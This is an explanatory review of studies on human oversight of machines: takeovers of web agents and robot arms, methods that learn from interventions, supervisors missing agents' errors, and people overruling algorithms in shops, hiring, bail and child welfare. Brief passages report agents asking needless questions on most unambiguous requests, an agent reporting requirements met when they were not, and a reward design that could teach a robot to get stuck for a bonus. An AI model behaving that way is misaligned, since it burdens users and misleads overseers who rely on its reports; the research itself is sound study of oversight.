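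The monitor has to learn from successes as well as failures, so it can only be used where teams sometimes succeed. Two of the models considered for GovSim almost never did, and the researchers had to choose stronger ones. They also trained separate monitors for each game and type of member, so a new team with a new task would need its own record of wins and losses before anyone could trust the warnings. Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error, because a member misled by a false clue may be confidently wrong and have very low entropy. A monitor that relied mainly on entropy would not stop that member from making the accusation.

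### Small samples and willing teammates

Laboratories allow more control than real operations do. Barnes and colleagues could move the same tracks from one member's quarter to another's, and nobody was harmed when a team did badly. They also argue that a general theory of teamwork should hold in a laboratory, so a failure there would count against it. In support, they cite a review that found a correlation above 0.70 between effects in the laboratory and in the field. Topics with large effects in one setting therefore tend to have large effects in the other, but this doesn't mean that a specific figure, such as one missed track per act of help, would apply to a hospital.

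One reason to be careful with such numbers is that the students had been playing for less than two hours. Porter and colleagues found that the benefit of help disappeared between the first round and the second. A crew that has worked together for years may benefit even less from help, except when something happens that they have never practised.

Small samples are a persistent problem because each team counts as one observation. Barnes and colleagues recruited 272 people but had only 68 scores to compare. A study of 68 teams has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.33, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, it would need 194 teams, or 776 people in teams of four. Nancy Cooke, who led Arizona State's part of ASIST, says in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) that team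 studies are usually too small because it is hard to get everyone together at the same time. Her centre has produced data from 1,160 Minecraft games, which ASU describes as the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI. More games reduce chance errors, but they don't show whether an adviser's messages lowered a team's score or were sent because the team was already doing badly.

These experiments also involve very little conflict over control. A student who cleared a track from a teammate's quarter didn't stop the teammate from working there. Players could ignore the artificial advisers, and the language models had no way to object to a restart. The results therefore apply best to help and advice, and much less to a rescuer who takes the controls from a drone that is still flying itself, or to how well she flies it in the first few seconds.

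## Experiments in which people take over from robots and software agents

To study takeovers, researchers need a machine that keeps working until someone stops it, and a log of what the person and the machine did. Most experiments use software agents that operate websites or write code, or robot arms that pick up and assemble objects. Researchers can see from the logs when people step in, how well they do the machine's job, and what the machine can learn from the takeover.

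### Why people take over from a web agent

Guo and colleagues asked 20 participants to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding the trade-in value of a video game, and participants chose the other ten themselves. The agent worked inside the browser and ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. It highlighted each action it proposed, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over the page.

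Participants stepped in for three reasons. They corrected errors, such as when the agent set a location filter before finishing a product search or kept repeating an action that didn't work. They enforced preferences, both stated (shoes under $100) and unstated (a brand of toothpaste). They also made up for the agent's limits by handling drop-down menus and captchas. Some took over before anything had gone wrong because they feared an irreversible mistake.

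The toothpaste example shows that interventions can be hard to sort into warranted and needless ones. If a user overrides an agent because it picked a brand she dislikes, an outside reviewer would probably call the override needless, since the agent followed its instructions. Only she can say that it was warranted, and she may not have known she cared about the brand until she saw the agent's choice.

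Guo and colleagues also sorted the participants into four styles of supervision:

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | Who had control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively and briefly | Earlier in the task | Usually the agent |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Control went back and forth |
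| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually the person, who finished the task |

The four styles are a useful description, but they don't prove that there are four kinds of supervisor. The researchers used a clustering method that divides people into however many groups the user specifies, and they specified four. With 20 people, the groups averaged five members each.

It is unclear how much of the work people did. The paper reports totals of 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people, a human share of about 35%, while its table gives 22% for the shared tasks and 16% for the tasks people chose. The table's averages per task imply about 2,640 agent steps, close to the reported total, but only about 500 human steps. The larger human total may include clicks on the pause and resume buttons, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

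### Predicting when someone will step in

An agent that could predict when its user was about to step in could ask for help at that moment and otherwise keep working. Guo and colleagues trained two language models to make this prediction and report an improvement of 61.4–63.4% in accuracy, meaning percentage points. One model, Gemma 27B, went from predicting 23.9% of steps correctly to 85.3%, which is no better than always predicting no intervention. Before training, it called for help at nearly nine steps in ten, although people stepped in at only about one in seven, so much of what it learned was that interventions are rare.

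The published precision and recall imply that the trained Gemma model caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two worked examples and allowed to reason, caught 21 but raised 74 false alarms. Gemini therefore raised 79 more alarms than Gemma, of which about one in six (13) were correct. That rate may be acceptable if the user can answer an alarm at a glance, but a user who loses her train of thought each time would probably prefer Gemma.

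The researchers then built the predictor into a working agent, which asked for help only when it expected the user to step in. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new people tried it. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the original 20 had rated the earlier agent. Guo and colleagues describe this as a rise in usefulness, though the rating averages six questions on matters such as the user's sense of control and whether the effort of stepping in was justified.

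They credit the whole improvement to the predictor because nothing else in the agent had changed, but the group of users was also different. Users were not randomly assigned to the two agents, the four who came back may have been the most enthusiastic, and the 12 newcomers had never used the earlier agent. Ratings also don't measure task success. In the offline test, the trained models missed 29 of the 37 moments when people had stepped in, so an agent that relies on them may seem pleasantly unobtrusive while making mistakes the user would have wanted to stop.

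### Stepping in after progress has stalled

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied the timing of takeovers more closely. Eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, such as lifting a block or moving a can, for 24 training runs in total. They watched the arm from two camera angles and could steer it with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves in every direction. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

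Earlier simulations had mostly assumed that people react to the robot's latest action. To test this, the researchers used their learned value functions to divide the value of the robot's action at each step by the value of the best available action. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. They also measured progress, the value of the current situation minus its value a few steps earlier. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for all eight people and all three tasks.

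From this they built a simple model of a supervisor, which becomes more likely to step in when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. They tested it on human data that they had not used to fit it:

| Model of the supervisor | Share of its calls that were right | Share of real interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to poor progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to a poor action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
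| Steps in at random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong, so much about when people step in remains unexplained. The best-fitting threshold was below zero, at −0.158. The value shrinks by 1% for each step from the goal, so a drop of about that size, from 0.80 to 0.64, means the arm has gone from about 22 steps away to about 44, as might happen if it dropped the can. The clearest trigger therefore seems to have been a loss of progress rather than a pause.

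The evidence that people don't react to single actions is weaker. An action that wastes one step lowers the value by only about 1%, so the ratio will be close to 1 for most actions, good or bad. People also take time to react, so someone who takes over several steps after seeing a bad action would produce the same data as someone who was watching for a lack of progress. The paper also describes the participants as stepping in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If the researchers had told them to do that, the instruction would explain part of the result.

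Waiting for a stall can be good judgement, because machines correct many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by language-model agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. If the rescuer's drone also undid about half of its wrong turns without losing points, leaving a wrong action alone would lose about 50 points on average instead of 100, and her intervention threshold would rise from 0.17 to 0.30. Duan and colleagues recommend stepping in only for errors the agent is unlikely to fix, which requires being able to identify them.

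### How good the corrections were

The corrections in the robot study were often poor. After a typical human action during a takeover, the arm needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach its goal as after the best action. In ordinary demonstrations, where a person did the whole task, it needed 1.91 times as many. In 83% of takeovers, the arm approached its goal more slowly than it would have under an expert controller.

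Even so, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These percentages don't measure how much each correction gained or lost, so a few large gains could still outweigh many small losses.

Some of the poor scores reflect the situation more than the person's skill. A takeover tends to begin in an awkward position, and the reference controller had trained on the same task for far longer than any participant. By the end of training, the arm also preferred different actions from those its supervisors had shown it, although both succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts. If a robot has learned to grasp a can from the left and its supervisor takes over to grasp it from the right, the change of plan loses time even though her plan is just as good.

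A study of eight people can support only modest conclusions. The 200,000 steps make the measurements for each person precise, but they provide little evidence about anyone else. Even if the pattern held for only 69% of trained operators, all eight people in a random sample would show it about one time in twenty. The participants also already knew how to steer robots, worked at a screen, and risked nothing worse than dropping a virtual can. A novice or a frightened driver might step in sooner and steer worse.

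### Teaching the system that was overruled

After a person hands back control, a robot can learn from the takeover. Suppose a robot arm trying to put a peg into a hole keeps pushing it against the rim. Its supervisor takes over, backs the peg off, lines it up and inserts it. The robot could learn from her movements, from the fact that she stepped in, or from the peg ending up in the hole, and researchers have built methods that use each of these.

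The oldest approach is to train a robot to copy demonstrations. Once a small error takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, it has no example to follow and each mistake leads to another. In DAgger, a method from 2011, an expert therefore gave the right action for situations the robot itself had got into. But the expert often had to do this without full control of the robot. A driver whose steering wheel works only some of the time will start to steer oddly, and the robot then copies the odd steering.

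*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives the expert full control for as long as she wants it. The learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered a dangerous situation. She then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The program adds only her actions during the takeover to its examples, then retrains on the whole collection. In a test on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars, the resulting driver had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger driver had one collision and left the road once, and the driver trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues say there was too little driving for these differences to be statistically meaningful.

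They also used the timing of her takeovers to set a threshold for the learner's uncertainty. The learner was a group of neural networks, and they measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' chosen actions differed. The program recorded this measure whenever she took over, and the threshold was the average of the last quarter of the records. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. A designer could use such a threshold to decide when the machine should give up control, though Kelly and colleagues left that for later work.

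A robot that learns by copying corrections can become no better than those corrections. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to brake hard, when it should learn not to get so close. Their method instead uses reinforcement learning. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid behavior that leads people to step in. In the peg example, it would learn not to push against the rim, even if the supervisor was bad at inserting pegs.

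This requires the supervisor to step in more often after bad actions than after good ones. A needless takeover teaches the robot to avoid something it was doing right, and an error the supervisor misses gets the same reward, 0, as a good action. Luo and colleagues report that their results were on average two to three times better than those of the best DAgger variants, and that the difference was larger when the supervisor steered badly. Most of those tests used programs instead of human supervisors.

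HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards the robot for completing the task. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), it stores demonstrations and corrections in the memory from which the robot learns. The robot estimates the value of each action from what followed, so clumsy corrections get lower values than good ones. The robot can come to outperform its supervisor, but the method does not steer it toward trying her corrections before other actions. It may therefore need a lot of practice, and many takeovers, to learn that backing off the peg works.

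### A bonus for corrected steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, aims to speed up the robot's learning without relying too heavily on the supervisor. It adds a small bonus to the task reward for each corrected step, which makes the robot more likely to try what the supervisor did. The task reward then confirms her approach if it works, and the robot can still settle on another if it doesn't. The method also gives the robot a mild push to copy her.

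A bonus of this kind can backfire. Reinforcement learning passes value back from an outcome to the actions that led to it. If takeovers earn a bonus, getting stuck gains value too, because it prompts the supervisor to take over.

Suppose the task value is 0.50 once the peg is stuck against the rim and the supervisor steps in, and the bonus is 0.10. A careful approach, which avoids the rim, leads to a state worth 0.55. Values shrink by 1% per step. With a single value estimate, her correction is worth 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, so pushing the peg against the rim is worth 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59. The careful approach is worth 0.99 × 0.55, or about 0.54, so the robot learns to jam the peg.

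Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates. The task estimate ignores the bonus. The optimistic estimate, which guides the robot's choices, adds the bonus to the corrected step but takes the value of everything after a step from the task estimate. Her correction is still worth 0.60 to a robot that is already stuck, but jamming the peg is now worth 0.99 × 0.50, about 0.50, so the robot prefers the careful approach. In simulation, the version with two estimates worked about equally well over a fifty-fold range of bonuses, while a version with only one estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

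The researchers tested Q-OIL with four people, who each used six methods to supervise simulated robot arms on two tasks. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. This is evidence about how quickly they learn, and either might have caught up with more training.

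On a real arm, one person supervised the robot as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than with the other methods, for about 30% less human effort. They also tried two harder tasks with a two-armed robot that had already learned from demonstrations, and compared Q-OIL with a method that lacks the bonus:

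| | Q-OIL | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 attempts |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 attempts |
| Training steps under human control, bottle task | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Training steps under human control, coffee task | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The difference in the bottle task is too large to be explained by luck in the test attempts. In the coffee task, the gap was seven successes to three, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 18% of the time. The paper seems to report only one training run per method on each task, so a lucky run could account for part of either result.

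### What each method assumes about the person

The four methods make different assumptions about which part of the supervisor's judgement is reliable:

| Method | What the robot learns from a takeover | What has to be true of the person |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | To do what she did | She notices danger quickly and steers well |
| RLIF | To avoid what it did just before | She steps in mostly after bad actions, but may steer badly |
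| HIL-SERL | How well each action worked, including hers | Her corrections succeed often enough to be useful examples |
| Q-OIL | To try what she did, then judge by the result | Her corrections lead roughly the right way, though they may be clumsy |

HIL-SERL and Q-OIL also need a reliable signal that the task has succeeded, while HG-DAgger and RLIF do not. This signal is easy to arrange when a robot is putting a peg in a hole, but much harder when a drone is searching a building, because nobody may know for days whether it missed someone.

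When Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of simulated supervisors, the ranking of the methods changed. Most methods did well with supervisors who always succeeded at the task, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its biggest lead with supervisors who succeeded only about half the time. Copying the supervisor may therefore lose little when the supervisor is an expert, but it is probably a poor choice with ordinary users.

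The ranking also depended on when the simulated supervisors stepped in. HIL-SERL did better when they intervened at random, and HG-DAgger did better when they reacted to single bad actions. Only the progress-based model produced the same ranking of six methods as the four real people did. That supports the model, but four people on two tasks are limited evidence for choosing the simulated human used to test everyone else's methods.

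Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language-model agents. In an example from *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft she means, although only one is addressed to him. The models studied asked needless questions like this on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. Each question is a small intervention by the machine, and the user's answer could serve as a label that teaches it to stop asking. The labels in the experiments came from a rule-based program that imitated a supervisor. Human annotators who judged the cases blind agreed with the program, but the method has not yet been tested on the messy logs of real users.

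### Errors that supervisors don't notice

A log of interventions leaves out the errors that everyone missed, so a robot that learns from takeovers can't learn from those errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports unusually full records of a laboratory team of one person and several AI agents. The agent that led the team introduced the most errors and caught many of its own. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in how they were collecting data. The agents also corrected the person for naming the wrong data folder and for giving a value that was off by a factor of ten. In 59–68% of the corrections, at least two team members took part in introducing, finding or fixing the error. But nobody had planted the errors, so the records can't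 show what share of all errors the team found.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent and planted defects in some of the agent's work. Some defects made a check fail, while others passed every check. Participants readily recognised faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that passed and remained confident that the code was right. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

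Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people and found a likely reason. People said they checked less once an agent had done well for a while, and one described being jolted back to attention when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Checking less is a reasonable way to save effort when errors are obvious, but it fails for errors that are hard to notice, which are where a human supervisor is most needed.

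People who notice an agent's error don't always manage to correct it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a web agent's real errors instead of planted ones. Twelve employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once, and could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. People and agent together gave the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, so they also had to decide which price to use.

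A follow-up study tested whether a better display would help. Twelve other people judged whether finished answers were right, using either the agent's ordinary log or a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The published figures imply the following:

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
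| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time and may have prevented two needless rejections, but it didn't help people catch more errors. People were also more confident when they missed an error, though the size of this increase is very uncertain because it is based on 11 missed errors in each condition. In an earlier test of other displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a bad step, and a tidy summary may make that step harder to notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks beside the requirements added to the false confidence, because the interface showed one whenever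 the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if it hadn't.

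## Field studies of people overruling algorithmic decisions

Some organisations let employees in their everyday work overrule an algorithm's decisions or recommendations, such as which products a shop should stock, and record the outcomes. To estimate what would have happened under the other decision, researchers have used randomised experiments, courts that assign cases almost at random, and once a software fault.

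### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a test at a chain of car-parts shops. The chain had a data-driven tool that flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule the tool and keep a product on the shelf. For each of about 4,400 products, the chain followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant in the other 85%.

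The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them only on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon need repairs.

The experiment tested only overrides in which merchants kept products the tool would have removed, not those in which they removed products it would have kept. The gain on growing products fell by roughly half or more when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, so a few products probably account for much of the gain.

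### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

In a second experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that these adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

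The researchers also worked out when a merchant's changes make forecasts less erratic. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)

The variance therefore falls only if cov(ε, η) < −½·var(η). The merchant's changes have to offset the algorithm's errors enough to outweigh the variance they add. A merchant who knows something useful can still make the forecasts worse if she also makes many changes for no good reason.

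In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,768. When a merchant raised a forecast by 10 units, the algorithm's forecast had typically been about 8.7 units too low, which is more than the 5 units needed to break even.

The tenth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the ten margin groups, all in the lower half, adjustments reduced profits. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, whether the margin was high or low. The chain could probably have kept nearly all the gain, and saved much of the merchants' time, by asking them to review only the top fifth.

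The size of the gain is uncertain. When Kesavan and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values, the estimated effect shrank to about a seventh of its original size, although automation alone still did worse than automation with human adjustments.

The two experiments are consistent with the idea that people should correct the information an algorithm uses and leave the decision to the algorithm. For example, the rescuer would correct the "cleared" mark on the drone's map instead of steering the drone. But the experiments don't establish this, because removing a product and forecasting its sales are different tasks. A direct test would randomly give some merchants control of the forecast and others control of the final decision for the same products.

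Forecast adjustments have a weaker record elsewhere. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, in which adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments usually helped, especially when they were large. Perhaps people raise forecasts out of general optimism but need a specific reason to cut them. Kesavan and colleagues stress, however, that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily bring more profit.

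### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test produced a recommendation about each applicant, which managers could overrule. According to an early abstract, 131 locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that didn't. Workers stayed about 15% longer when the firm used the test.

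Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar pools of applicants and found that those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. They conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more about the applicants.

The main weakness is that managers chose how often to overrule the test, so something else about them or their workplaces could explain the result. Suppose a branch is so unpleasant that the best applicants turn down its offers and the people it does hire soon leave. Its manager will seem to have passed over people the test recommended in favor of workers who didn't stay. Length of employment is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a mediocre worker may stay for years.

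### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as previous convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest. It recommended detaining the riskiest 16% and releasing the rest. The judges overruled 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

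The researchers defined misconduct as a released defendant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A strict judge will usually see less misconduct because she releases fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants in 100, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Some of those 80 were in jail because she had detained them, so the researchers faced the selective-labels problem. To get around it, they used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift and period. Because different judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could plot defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate for each judge, then extend the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant in the group had gone free.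 They repeated this for groups with different maximum risk scores.

At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everyone had been released is only 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges were detaining people who were, on average, safer than those they released. The 9% figure is very uncertain, because an error of 1 percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about 6 points. Releasing everyone would also have increased total misconduct slightly, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants,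 because people in jail can't miss court or be arrested again.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on extending those lines. If the researchers had instead considered only the best and worst possible behaviour for every detained defendant, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. However, several other ways of drawing the lines gave similar results. The 69% figure is less certain than the 90%, because its standard error is 14 percentage points.

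### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably which judges these were, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The first group increased misconduct by an average of 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, and the rest reduced it by 1.5. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half.

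The better judges didn't overrule the algorithm noticeably more or less often than the others. This is a reason for caution about the hiring study, which compared managers by how often they made overrides. Experience, political party and a law degree also made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

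Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They also reacted more to dramatic cases. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, and the better judges' rate didn't detectably change.

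In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. In their actual decisions, at the same risk score, the better judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, while the weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to require money bail.

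If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, the better judges' advantage may come partly from setting these conditions for the people they released. The comparison may therefore overstate how well they predict who is dangerous.

### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Workers decide which reports to pass on for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to pass it on.

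For a time, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of the true figures. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Researchers could not have run this as an experiment, because they would have had to deliberately give workers false information about children in danger.

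The workers relied on more than the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to about 15% of the others. Of all reports labelled mandatory, the workers sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of the mislabelled ones.

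They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these reports about as often as reports correctly scored in the same range. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing errors in Maryland that found the opposite pattern, in which judges discounted mistakenly harsh recommendations but tended to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may find it easier to correct an error when doing so avoids the mistake they fear most.

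The workers were well equipped to catch the errors because they heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer workers might not do as well.

The recalculated score is only another estimate, so a worker who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. A more serious weakness is that the fault didn't affect families at random. Replacing a figure with zero matters only if the true figure isn't zero, so the fault mainly affected families with something on record, and workers could see those records.

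After the tool arrived, the share of truly high-risk reports that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%, which suggests that the scores influenced them. But workers investigated such reports about as often when the displayed score was far too low, which suggests the opposite. The families with false low scores may have had histories that would have worried any worker who looked them up. If so, the study shows that workers can catch errors when the evidence is plain, but it is weaker evidence that they can catch subtler ones.

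### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital software may warn a doctor that the drug she is prescribing interacts with one the patient already takes. Hospitals call it an override when she dismisses the alert, even though the decision was always hers. Clinicians dismiss many such alerts, and in some systems most of them, possibly because the alerts are poor.

Consider two imaginary hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
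|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts about a real danger | 100 | 700 |
| Real dangers that clinicians dismissed | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms that clinicians dismissed | 880 | 300 |
| Override rate | 89% | 50% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99% | 60% |

Hospital A has the higher override rate, but its clinicians are more careful. They acted on 90% of the real dangers, compared with 71% at Hospital B. The problem at Hospital A is the software, whose alerts are wrong nine times in ten. If managers there required an override rate of 50%, clinicians would have to act on 500 alerts, at least 400 of them false.

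Even good clinicians may get worse at handling alerts in such a hospital, because someone who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a week may dismiss the next alert without reading it. Removing the least useful alerts could therefore make them more likely to notice the rest.

When clinicians dismiss alerts, chart review can show whether the alerts or the clinicians were at fault. Reviewers take a sample of dismissed alerts, read the patients' records, and judge each dismissal by criteria agreed beforehand. For example, they might accept the dismissal of an allergy alert if the patient has since taken the drug safely, or of an interaction alert if the doctor ordered blood tests to watch for the effect. If two reviewers judge the same cases separately, their disagreements show how much the judgments depend on the reviewer.

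A reviewer may call a sound decision inappropriate because the doctor didn't write down her reason, or judge her more harshly after learning that the patient was harmed. Reviewing only dismissed alerts also misses cases where a doctor obeyed a false alarm and withheld a drug the patient needed. Even judging correctly whether a dismissal was appropriate doesn't establish whether obeying the alert would have changed what happened to the patient.

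Studies of treatment guidelines come closer to measuring that. According to Angelova and colleagues, a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. Departing from a guideline may therefore reflect either ignorance or expertise.

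### The results together

| Who overruled what | Comparison | Average effect of overrides | Where they did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants kept products a tool wanted to remove | Randomly chosen stores that followed the tool | Profitability fell by 5.77% | Products with growing sales |
| Merchants changed an algorithm's demand forecasts | Products left to automation | Profitability rose by 4.92% | High-margin products |
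| Managers hired against a test | Managers with similar applicants who overruled it less | Worse hires | Not identified |
| Judges rejected bail recommendations | The algorithm at the same release rate | Misconduct rose by 2.4 points | About one judge in ten |
| Hotline workers departed from risk scores | Reports with correct and incorrect scores | No overall estimate | Scores that were far too low |

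Three of the four average effects are negative, but five studies are too few to establish a general success rate for overrides. The outcomes aren't comparable, and researchers often choose settings where they already suspect a problem. The tools were also simple by current standards. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the bail algorithm's point system with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

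### Does knowing more explain the difference?

A common explanation is that overrides help when people have information the system lacks, and hurt when people only reweigh what it has already used. The child-welfare workers fit this well, because they could see records that the faulty tool had read as zeros. The merchants fit it too, because they did better with new products. In the forecasting experiment, their changes cut the average squared error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35, but left it almost unchanged for established ones (2.26 and 2.25).

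In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the algorithm used, then estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the judges had always decided as predicted. If the weaker judges' main mistake was to weigh those facts badly, the predicted decisions should have been nearly as bad as the real ones. But the predicted decisions raised misconduct by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the real ones. Adding other facts from the judges' files to the model increased the 0.7 to 1.0. Bad weighting therefore explains little of the harm. Inconsistency may explain much more, because most of the harm came from decisions that didn't follow any pattern the model could find.

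The evidence for why the better judges did better is also indirect. The facts in their files accounted for at most about 0.2 points of their 1.5-point advantage. Angelova and colleagues attribute the rest to good use of information the algorithm didn't have. But the judges usually decided from the file before the hearing, so it is unclear what else they knew. Supervision and treatment could explain some of the remainder.

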